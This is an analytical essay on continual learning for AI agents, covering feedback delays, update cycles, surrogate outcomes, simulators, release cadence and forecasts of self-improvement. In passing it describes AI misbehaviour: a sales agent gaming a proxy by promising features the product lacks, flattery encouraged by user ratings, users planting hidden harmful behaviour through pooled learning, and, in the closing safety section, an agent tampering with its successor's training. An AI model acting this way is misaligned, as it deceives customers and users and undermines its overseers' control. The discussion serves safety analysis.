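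Rollback limits how long a bad version stays in use. OpenAI took about five days from starting the GPT-4o release to finishing the rollback. In that time, a product on a five-hour cycle could release 24 versions. If the problem had built up gradually, the developer would have to work out how far back to go. Restoring old weights doesn't recall the emails an agent has sent or correct what its users now believe. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the bad version's notes remain until someone removes them.

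## How quickly deployment can teach a model

Cursor can update Composer every five hours partly because programmers usually react to an edit within an hour. An agent that negotiates supply contracts may have to wait months to find out whether it got a good deal, and faster computers won't shorten the wait.

### The parts of a cycle

Define a cycle as the time from when one checkpoint starts serving users to when its successor does:

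cycle time = wait for the outcome + collection + training + checks + release.

The wait runs from an action to its result, and collection is the time it takes to gather enough sessions. If Cursor waits an hour for reactions, the other stages take about four hours. The table shows what happens if only the wait changes:

| Wait for the outcome | Cycles a year | Cycles a year if the other stages take two hours |
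|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1,750 (about 33 a week) | 2,900 |
| One week | 51 | 52 |
| One quarter | 4 | 4 |

Checking a new version of a model before release can take longer than waiting for the outcomes it learns from. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes "multiple weeks" of looking for weaknesses before a limited preview on 26 June, and OpenAI began the wider release on 9 July. If every version needed three weeks of checks, a developer could complete only about 17 cycles a year, even with instant feedback. A small update also needs testing, though less than a new flagship model. Transformer reports computer scientist Yejin Choi's warning that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after release.

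### More agents, same wait

If 100 agents need ten days to collect enough sessions, 1,000 agents need one day. But if each action takes 90 days to show its result, all 1,000 agents have to wait 90 days.

A developer can overlap the cycles by updating the model every day with the results that arrive that day. After the first 90 days, the model would be updated daily, but each update would use actions chosen by a checkpoint about 90 updates old. When Fallah and colleagues kept old attempts in training for 50 updates, training collapsed with one of their methods but not with another.

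Old results can also make training overshoot. Suppose a sales agent offers so many discounts that customers start waiting for them. Training reduces the discounts, but for the next 90 days the results still come from customers who expected a discount. Training therefore keeps cutting discounts after the agent has reached the right level.

Data can go stale even when outcomes arrive quickly. In AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), Ronak Malde, founder of Karanam's company Trajectory, calls current practice "pseudo-continual" because records arrive continuously but models still train on them in offline batches.

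Customers and prices change too. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that deployed agents should therefore never stop learning, whereas most reinforcement-learning systems in use stay fixed until their performance degrades. But if results take a quarter to arrive, an agent can only learn what worked with the customers and prices of three months earlier.

### How many sessions it takes to see an improvement

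Suppose a developer compares two versions whose success rate is around p and wants to detect a difference of δ. Each version needs about

n = 16p(1 − p)/δ²

sessions. The 16 comes from the usual standards for such a test, which are a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. To meet both, the difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8², or about 16, times p(1 − p)/δ².

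At a success rate of 50 per cent, detecting a change of one percentage point takes 40,000 sessions for each version. Changes in rare failures take far more sessions to detect. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 sessions and the new version prevents a tenth of them, each version needs about 1.6 million sessions. The developer would then compare about 1,600 failures with 1,440.

Shopify, whose software runs online shops, has an agent that answers merchants' questions about their stores and handles up to 2,000 requests a minute. If each request counts as a session, that rate would provide enough sessions for the first comparison in 40 minutes and for the second in about 27 hours. A company that negotiates 200 large contracts a quarter would need 100 years for the first comparison. In a year, it would have enough contracts to detect a change of 10 percentage points.

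Training can use weaker evidence than this, because one update combines a little evidence about each of many behaviours. But that evidence is just as noisy, which is why Cursor needs large batches. A developer still needs the full number of sessions to tell whether an update helped.

### Longer tasks and more users

Agents increasingly work for a long time before anyone checks the result. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work on ambiguous engineering problems for days. If the user returns after two days, and the rest of the deployment and training cycle takes only four hours, as it does at Cursor, there would be time for only about three cycles a week instead of 33.

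Users' judgements of finished work may be more informative than their judgements of single edits, as Cursor expects. Suppose the better of two policies gets one percentage point more approval when users judge single edits, but five points more when they judge finished work. The developer then needs 1,600 sessions per policy, instead of 40,000, to tell which policy is better.

Use is growing and computing is getting cheaper. Jackson and colleagues describe 10- to 100-fold increases in the volume of text that models process for users. With 100 times as many sessions, a developer can detect a change one tenth as large in the same time. Fable 5.2 costs 20 per cent less per token than its predecessor, and Shopify estimates that its own small model could do for about $1 million a year what a frontier model would do for $27 million. These savings let developers train and test more often. They help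 most in fields where outcomes already arrive quickly, so the gap in learning speed between coding and contract negotiation could widen.

### Early proxies for late outcomes

A developer can wait less by learning from an early sign of the final result. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019), an economics paper, applies a careful version of this method to a job-training experiment in California whose effects on employment took nine years to observe in full.

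The method first uses data that include both early and late outcomes to estimate how the early ones predict the late ones. It then predicts the late outcome for each participant in a new experiment and compares the average predictions for the two groups. Athey and colleagues found that employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's long-term effect. The standard error was also 35 per cent smaller, a reduction that would otherwise require about 2.4 times as many participants.

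The method works only if the programme affects the late outcome entirely through the early ones, and if early outcomes predict late ones in the same way in both sets of data. A programme that pushed people into jobs that end after two years would look better than it was. Athey and colleagues mention that cancer studies similarly use tumour size as a proxy for death, but a drug could shrink tumours and still harm patients in other ways.

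Training an agent on a proxy is riskier than using the proxy to evaluate a programme, because training reinforces any behaviour that raises the proxy. A sales agent rewarded for signed contracts may learn to promise features the product lacks. Once it gets signatures this way, they no longer predict renewals.

Shopify retrains its agent daily, using a judge model's score as a proxy for whether a conversation helped the merchant. When a conversation scores badly, a panel of models suggests a repair, and the software replays the conversation with that advice. If the new version passes, Shopify adds it to the training data. Merchants never react to the replays, so the judge has to predict what would have helped them.

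Shopify advises checking such a judge against past A/B tests, to see whether it gives higher scores to the versions that did better on measures such as engagement and retention. The outcomes of those tests are already known, so the developer doesn't have to wait for new ones in every cycle. But the tests cover old versions of the agent. After months of training on the judge's score, a new version may raise that score in ways no earlier version did, and only new outcomes would reveal this.

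### Practising with delayed consequences

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces a simulator in which the full effect of a mistake takes weeks to appear. A model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler for 90 days. When shelves are empty, the records don't show how much more shoppers would have bought. In two of the three conditions, restaurants that receive too little also cut their later orders. The model can protect them with emergency purchases, but these cost about 2.5 times the normal price and use up cash. The model starts a new conversation each morning and carries its lessons forward in a notebook.

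Sixteen models completed 859 runs across six simulated businesses. Only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 a quarter. GPT-6 Astra earned the most, $7,749, while a scripted expert made $10,795. Bansal and colleagues examined nine of the models more closely in 323 quarters where customers reacted to shortfalls. The models connected falling orders with their own failures in 69 of those quarters. They also protected all six restaurant and catering customers within three days in only 12 of them.

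The researchers then tried to teach smaller open models. Rewarding a model for restocking single items well raised its daily score but lowered profit over 90 days, because delivery fees, ageing stock and shared cash link each day's decisions to the next. Training one model to imitate 65,235 tool calls from other models' profitable runs also failed. When it had to finish 24 quarters from day 60, it stopped with errors in 17 and never beat the original run.

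Training worked better when a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, started from the middle of old runs. The simulator restored a morning between day 60 and day 85, and the model played out the rest of the quarter four times. Each attempt received a reward of 1 if it ended with more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise. Training used only 64 attempts, in 16 groups of four, and only half the groups contained both 1s and 0s, which this kind of training needs.

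Bansal and colleagues tested the result for 12 quarters on a business they had kept out of training:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per quarter | $5,984 | $4,495 |
| Times per quarter the model withdrew customers' protection | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters that lost over $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Recognition that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7 per cent | 85.6 per cent |

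The model became more consistent, although it recognised hidden demand about as often as before. The improvement in profit could be due to chance, since its standard error was $1,133. To protect customers, the trained model spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra.

A simulator can run through a quarter as fast as the model can make decisions, whereas a live test takes the full quarter. Each version would need about 28 quarters for a gain of this size to reach two standard errors. That would take one wholesaler seven years per version, but 56 similar wholesalers could test both versions in one quarter. None of them could go back to day 60 and try again. But Bansal and colleagues had to specify how customers in the simulator react to shortfalls, and only real customers can show whether they got it right.

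### How often frontier developers update

OpenAI updated the Instant models in ChatGPT on 10 February, 3 March, 16 March and 28 May 2026, at intervals of about two to ten weeks. It released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and had an updated version in ChatGPT by early August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). GPT-6 Sol followed on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) links to reports on both releases.

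Other developers work at a similar pace. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026), and Fable 5.2 in November. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July (Fortune, 2026) and version 1.3 about eight weeks later (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026).

Elon Musk said on 17 February that Grok 4.2 could learn rapidly and would improve every week, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026). Grok 4.1 had spent two weeks in blind comparisons on live traffic (Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Hails Major Leap Forward With Grok 4.1 Update* (2025)), so weekly releases would need shorter or overlapping tests.

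Frequent releases don't show that a model is learning from its own actions. OpenAI says its 3 March update directly reflects user feedback on tone and relevance, but staff could have made it by reading complaints and writing new training examples. Developers can use live data to make a release decision much sooner than they can use it to teach a model a new skill. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had found an increase in flagged content.

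### A forecast for 2026

Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, Transformer reported. By early December, no frontier developer appears to have described a general-purpose model whose weights keep changing as it works. Malde said that a complete solution was still far away. Another talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), said that many companies have old records to train on but no live loop.

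The forecast therefore looks likely to be wrong, although "satisfying" is vague enough that Douglas might count daily retraining like Shopify's. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, set a stricter standard in his interview with Transformer. A system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and learn without overwriting what it already knew. Shopify's system doesn't meet that standard, because people choose the agent's task and define what counts as a good answer.

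### Delays in different fields

Even a system that met Liu's standard would have to wait for outcomes. In a summary of their work on proxies, Chetty and colleagues note that the effects of early-childhood programmes on lifetime earnings can take decades to appear. The delays given below for customer service and sales are rough assumptions, because actual delays vary widely between products.

| Field | Typical outcome and delay | What the delay permits |
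|---|---|---|
| Code | User's reaction within an hour; some hidden faults after months | Several updates a day for visible faults, but only a few a year for hidden ones |
| Customer service | Whether the problem returns within a week | About one fresh cycle a week |
| Sales | A signed contract after one to three months; renewal after a year | Four to 12 fresh cycles a year for signatures, but one for renewals |
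| Management | Profit after a quarter; the results of a strategy after years | At most four fresh cycles a year, with practice in simulators between them |
| Medicine | Symptoms after days or weeks; survival after years | Frequent cycles for symptoms, but less than one a year for survival without a reliable proxy |
| Public policy | Employment over several years; lifetime earnings after decades | A cycle about every 18 months with a good proxy, otherwise one a decade or fewer |

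## Whether broad ability has to come from deployment

When an action takes years to produce a result, a model can learn very little about that result from deployment in the meantime. This matters less if the model can become good at the work another way. People who write about AI disagree on whether it can, and therefore on how soon AI could become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost everything.

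### Work that nobody has recorded

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that AI could take over all of AI research and still not become superintelligent in other fields for a long time. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects a model that improves itself inside a data centre to get better at tests but little else.

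Reed first observes that models become good at what they practise. At Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, one engineer spends about a week on an environment that fixes a single observed failure in a leading model. If practice at one task made models much better at unrelated ones, he thinks AI companies would have demonstrated it by now.

Reed argues that models have nothing to practise on for most work. Programmers left a record of the work itself, because code is text. For most other jobs, the internet contains only descriptions, commentary and advice. Reed compares training on these to training AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that without the internet, teaching models to code would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other work is in that position today.

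Some of the missing data can't be collected in advance. A supplier's response to an offer doesn't exist until somebody makes the offer. Reed takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that people reveal their preferences through what they do in a market. Agents would therefore have to enter the economy and learn there, which Reed considers great news, though he expects it to be laborious and expensive.

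The argument could fail for work that can be simulated, because a lack of records wouldn't hold a model back there. AlphaZero didn't need records of human games because it could play against itself. The rules of chess let a computer work out what every move does and who has won.

### Learning pooled across copies

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton, also thinks that models will have to learn on the job, but he expects the result to be explosive. In a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he compared today's models to a line of saxophone students. The teacher lets each student try the instrument once, then sends them away and writes down what went wrong for the next student. No set of notes would let the last student play well on the first attempt, because each player has to build the skill through their own practice.

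Patel expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" once models can learn this way. Copies of one model would do different jobs and combine what they learned, so the model would in effect learn every job at once. It might become superintelligent quickly even if nobody improved its algorithms again. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

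Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was more cautious about the explosion. He expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years and arrive in stages, with competitors copying each advance. He also expected diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work and the next thousand would learn less.

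How quickly the returns from adding agents diminish depends on how much of the work consists of rare problems. Suppose each agent does one job a day and a certain problem comes up once in 10,000 jobs. A thousand agents would meet it once every ten days, and a million agents would meet it 100 times a day. The extra agents add little to what the model knows about everyday problems, but they are the only practical source of experience with rare ones.

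Pooling also requires customers' permission, which many businesses now refuse in their contracts. Dwarkesh Patel predicts in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026) that AI companies will bargain for this permission. They could subsidise customers who allow training on their sessions, or withhold their best models from those who refuse. That might overcome much of businesses' resistance.

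### Experience without customers

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that the data agents generate by acting will eventually far exceed the data people have written. They argue that imitation can't take a model far beyond what people already know. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think machines will have to do the same.

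Silver and Sutton object to human ratings for a similar reason. A rater who judges an action before seeing its consequences will mark down a strategy that is better than the rater realises. They would instead reward a health assistant according to measurements such as the user's resting heart rate and sleep. A learned function would select which measurements to reward for each user's goal, and would be corrected over time according to the user's satisfaction. But their list of possible rewards includes "likes" and "visits", which could encourage flattery, as users' ratings probably did in ChatGPT in 2025.

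Silver and Sutton use "experience" to mean more than deployment. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that achieved a medal-level score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 proofs that people had written in a formal language, then produced 100 million more by working with a program that checks each step. No customers were involved. The example therefore supports Silver and Sutton's view, but not the idea that experience has to come from a market.

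Outside mathematics and computing, much of the experience Silver and Sutton have in mind would come from laboratories, classrooms and patients. A new drug still needs time in trials, however good its designer is, and they suggest that such delays may act as a "natural brake" on how fast AI can improve itself.

### Automating the practice

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting on the forum LessWrong, thinks the nearest route to rapid self-improvement doesn't require deployment. In his comments on *Sparks of RSI?*, a post about recursive self-improvement, he argues that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the only current method that gives language models a wide variety of deep skills. What a model can now learn after release wouldn't make it good at chess, or fluent in a branch of mathematics it hadn't trained on. But applying reinforcement learning to a new task is largely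 routine engineering, and if AI can do it, models could keep gaining deep skills inside a data centre.

This would change how to interpret Reed's evidence from Mechanize, because adding skills one at a time would be slow only while people did it. Suppose a model lacks 10,000 skills and each takes an engineer one week to add. One engineer would need about 200 years, but 1,000 AI engineers working at the same pace would need ten weeks. But the AI engineers would still need a correct test for each skill, and nobody knows how to write one for much of the work in Reed's examples.

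Earlier in 2026, Nesov gave about a 10 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do nearly anything a person can, would arrive by the end of 2027. If it came that early, he expected automated research to be the cause. His median date was 2032 or 2033, and he put most of the probability on breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe or on surprising effects of more computing power.

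### What reading and a few experiments can do

A model may need little experience if reading has already taught it most of what it needs to know. In the study by Lampinen and colleagues, an agent learned to experiment by imitating recordings. A harder version of the task had ten variables, but only five mattered in any one trial, and a cue showed which five. The agent learned to test only those, even in combinations that never appeared in its training. Its passive training therefore halved the number of experiments it had to run.

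Lampinen and colleagues also tested a language model with 70 billion weights, trained only to predict text. The model had to change objects and see which choices succeeded in order to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the right object to pick. After four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features, it could solve new cases where the answer was the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Scientific papers and accounts of debugging contain many such explanations. Even so, the researchers expected models with some active training to develop more reliable strategies. Their test worlds were also far simpler than a business.

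An agent can also use what it has learned from reading to choose which experiments to run first. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that a language model learns roughly what causes what from scientific text, because the writers understood the causes they described.

A model that has the results of an intervention may still not use them properly. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small models on artificial worlds where a hidden confounder made one variable seem to lower another when it actually raised it. Each model saw four records from a world and had to predict what would happen if someone set the first variable to a given value. Xun trained a separate model for each mixture of evidence and tested all of them on the same 50 worlds:

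| Records the model saw | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Half observations, half interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Only interventions | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The middle row is the most informative. With only observations and a hidden confounder, the records could not have revealed the right direction. The models in the middle row also had intervention results and still followed the misleading observations in 19 worlds. Doubling the number of interventions didn't fix this, but with the observations deleted, the model got the direction right in seven of nine worlds.

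Xun also varied how much of the training consisted of questions about interventions, from none to all of it, while the records stayed observational. The models did not steadily get better at identifying causal direction, so adding deployment logs to the training data may not be enough. A working agent's context usually mixes records of what other people did with the results of its own actions, and the agent may rely on the wrong kind. Xun's main models had only about 26 million weights and couldn't choose their own experiments, so large agents may do better. But a model with 930 million weights still got directions wrong in 31.8 per cent of worlds with mixed records, compared with 6 per cent with interventions only.

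Reading can reduce the number of experiments an agent needs, but it doesn't make any of them faster. If an agent needs five experiments instead of ten, and each one takes three months to show its result and depends on the one before, the agent still needs 15 months.

### Progress inside AI companies

Recent progress has been fastest where computers can check the answers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly in software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

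Models' judgement has lagged behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, so the lag may not last.

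AI is also speeding up AI research. METR investigated Anthropic with unusually deep access and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

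The estimate changed some forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. They now think a company will probably have AI that can replace the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 per cent chance of this before 2029. They now also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

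These forecasts have changed a lot within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group judged that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Each revision pointed to faster progress, but forecasts that change this much can't support a precise date.

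The gains show that AI can improve very quickly in software and AI research without first spreading through the whole economy, which fits Nesov's argument. But they may still have depended on real use, because Anthropic's researchers give Claude real problems and see whether its work succeeds. This gives the company a small deployment of its own in the field where Claude is advancing. Reed accepts this exception, agreeing that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for code and for some legal, marketing and communications work.

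Nobody has yet tested the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to an excellent negotiator or manager. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Reed could accept every number in that extrapolation but reject its conclusion, because the numbers come mostly from work that computers can check.

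### Could a company do without the market?

A company could try to simulate the missing experience. Zvi Mowshowitz defends this approach in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, using Patel's example of an agent that does a small business's taxes. The whole job may take a week, but it consists of small tasks such as finding a receipt or filling in a form. A developer can check most of these separately and train a model on each.

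Reed doubts that automated researchers could tell whether such training had worked. Even in software, he points out, project maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that the automatic grader of SWE-bench, a well-known coding test, accepts. If a model passed the test 80 per cent of the time, only a little over 40 per cent of its work would be usable, and more training against the grader might raise the pass rate without raising the usable share.

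Both are probably right about their own examples. Written rules determine whether a tax return is correct, so a developer can build good practice returns. But a negotiation depends on how the other side reacts, and a simulated supplier, like the customers in Bansal and colleagues' simulator, reacts only as its designer expects.

A company could also buy the experience instead of simulating it. Reed suggests that Anthropic could build factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks this would still tie AI's progress to the pace and cost of the real economy, though customers would not see it happen.

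Others reply that better learning methods would need far less data. Reed answers that efficiency can't help when there is no relevant data. That is true when an agent starts work, but the agent gains relevant data with each dispute it handles. A more efficient method would still need deployment, but it could learn the job much faster. If a company settles 200 large contracts a quarter, a method that needs 10,000 of them would take 12.5 years, while one that needs 100 would have enough after about six weeks, plus the wait for results.

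Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's first post, thinks this kind of improvement is within reach. People learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting after a few cases. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each case, but Greenblatt considers both to be differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, roughly one three-thousandth of the number in a training run he expected soon. A model that learned as much as a person from the same amount of computing would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it reaches that efficiency.

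The automated researchers might then find the better method. Kokotajlo, also replying to Patel, argued that flexible learning on the job might not be invented until 2032 at the usual pace, but that superhuman programmers could produce it within the year. Patel finds this "super implausible", because the automated researchers would lack the basic learning ability that children have, and people have been looking for such an algorithm for most of a century.

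Reed also objects that nobody can tell which learning method is better without trying it on a varied set of real problems. This seems too strong. A developer could design a method on code and mathematics, then test how quickly it learns unfamiliar subjects such as games, robot control or experimental biology. Lampinen and colleagues' agent also shows, on a tiny scale, that a way of experimenting can carry over to new combinations of variables. Tests done before deployment might miss what is peculiar to customers and rivals. But Reed is more convincing about the facts an agent has to learn from particular people than about the general skill of learning, which a company may be able to develop largely in private.

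### Safety that depends on inexperience

Some people think language-model agents can't be very dangerous because they have so little experience of acting and seeing the results. How long this remains reassuring depends on where agents can get that experience.

If broad ability comes from deployment, the protection offered by a model's inexperience is temporary and shrinks with use. Reed expects a self-improved model that leaves its data centre to fare as he does at Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He prepares for weeks, and within five minutes the game looks nothing like his plans. But a model that had already negotiated for a million customers wouldn't be a beginner. Patel also worries that some users might deliberately teach a model a hidden harmful behaviour, which would spread to every copy if their learning were pooled.

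Slow deployment would at least give people warning and time to act. They could watch agents improve at one kind of work after another and restrict them before they became good at the most dangerous kinds. Patel suggests inspecting AI companies monthly or quarterly, because a check before release is of little use if the model changes every day. But competition could shorten the warning. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. A company that learns mainly from deployment would lose four months of learning by waiting that long, so he expects companies to release their best models sooner.

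If models can gain most of their ability without wide deployment, the protection fails earlier, and the public may not see it happen. Outsiders would depend on investigations like METR's at Anthropic, where the company could remove the most informative evidence from the published version. Reed suggests that policymakers may be paying too much attention to what AI companies do internally. That is a risky conclusion to draw from his argument, because he makes an exception for code.

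The exception matters a great deal for safety because an agent doesn't need every human skill to do serious harm. An agent that was superhuman at programming and AI research could break into computers or tamper with its successor's training, even if it couldn't run a restaurant. Agents can get plenty of practice at programming and often see the results within minutes, so inexperience gives the least protection there. It gives more protection against harm that requires winning over officials or outmanoeuvring rivals for years, unless a model that has read enough about these tasks needs only a little practice to become good at them.
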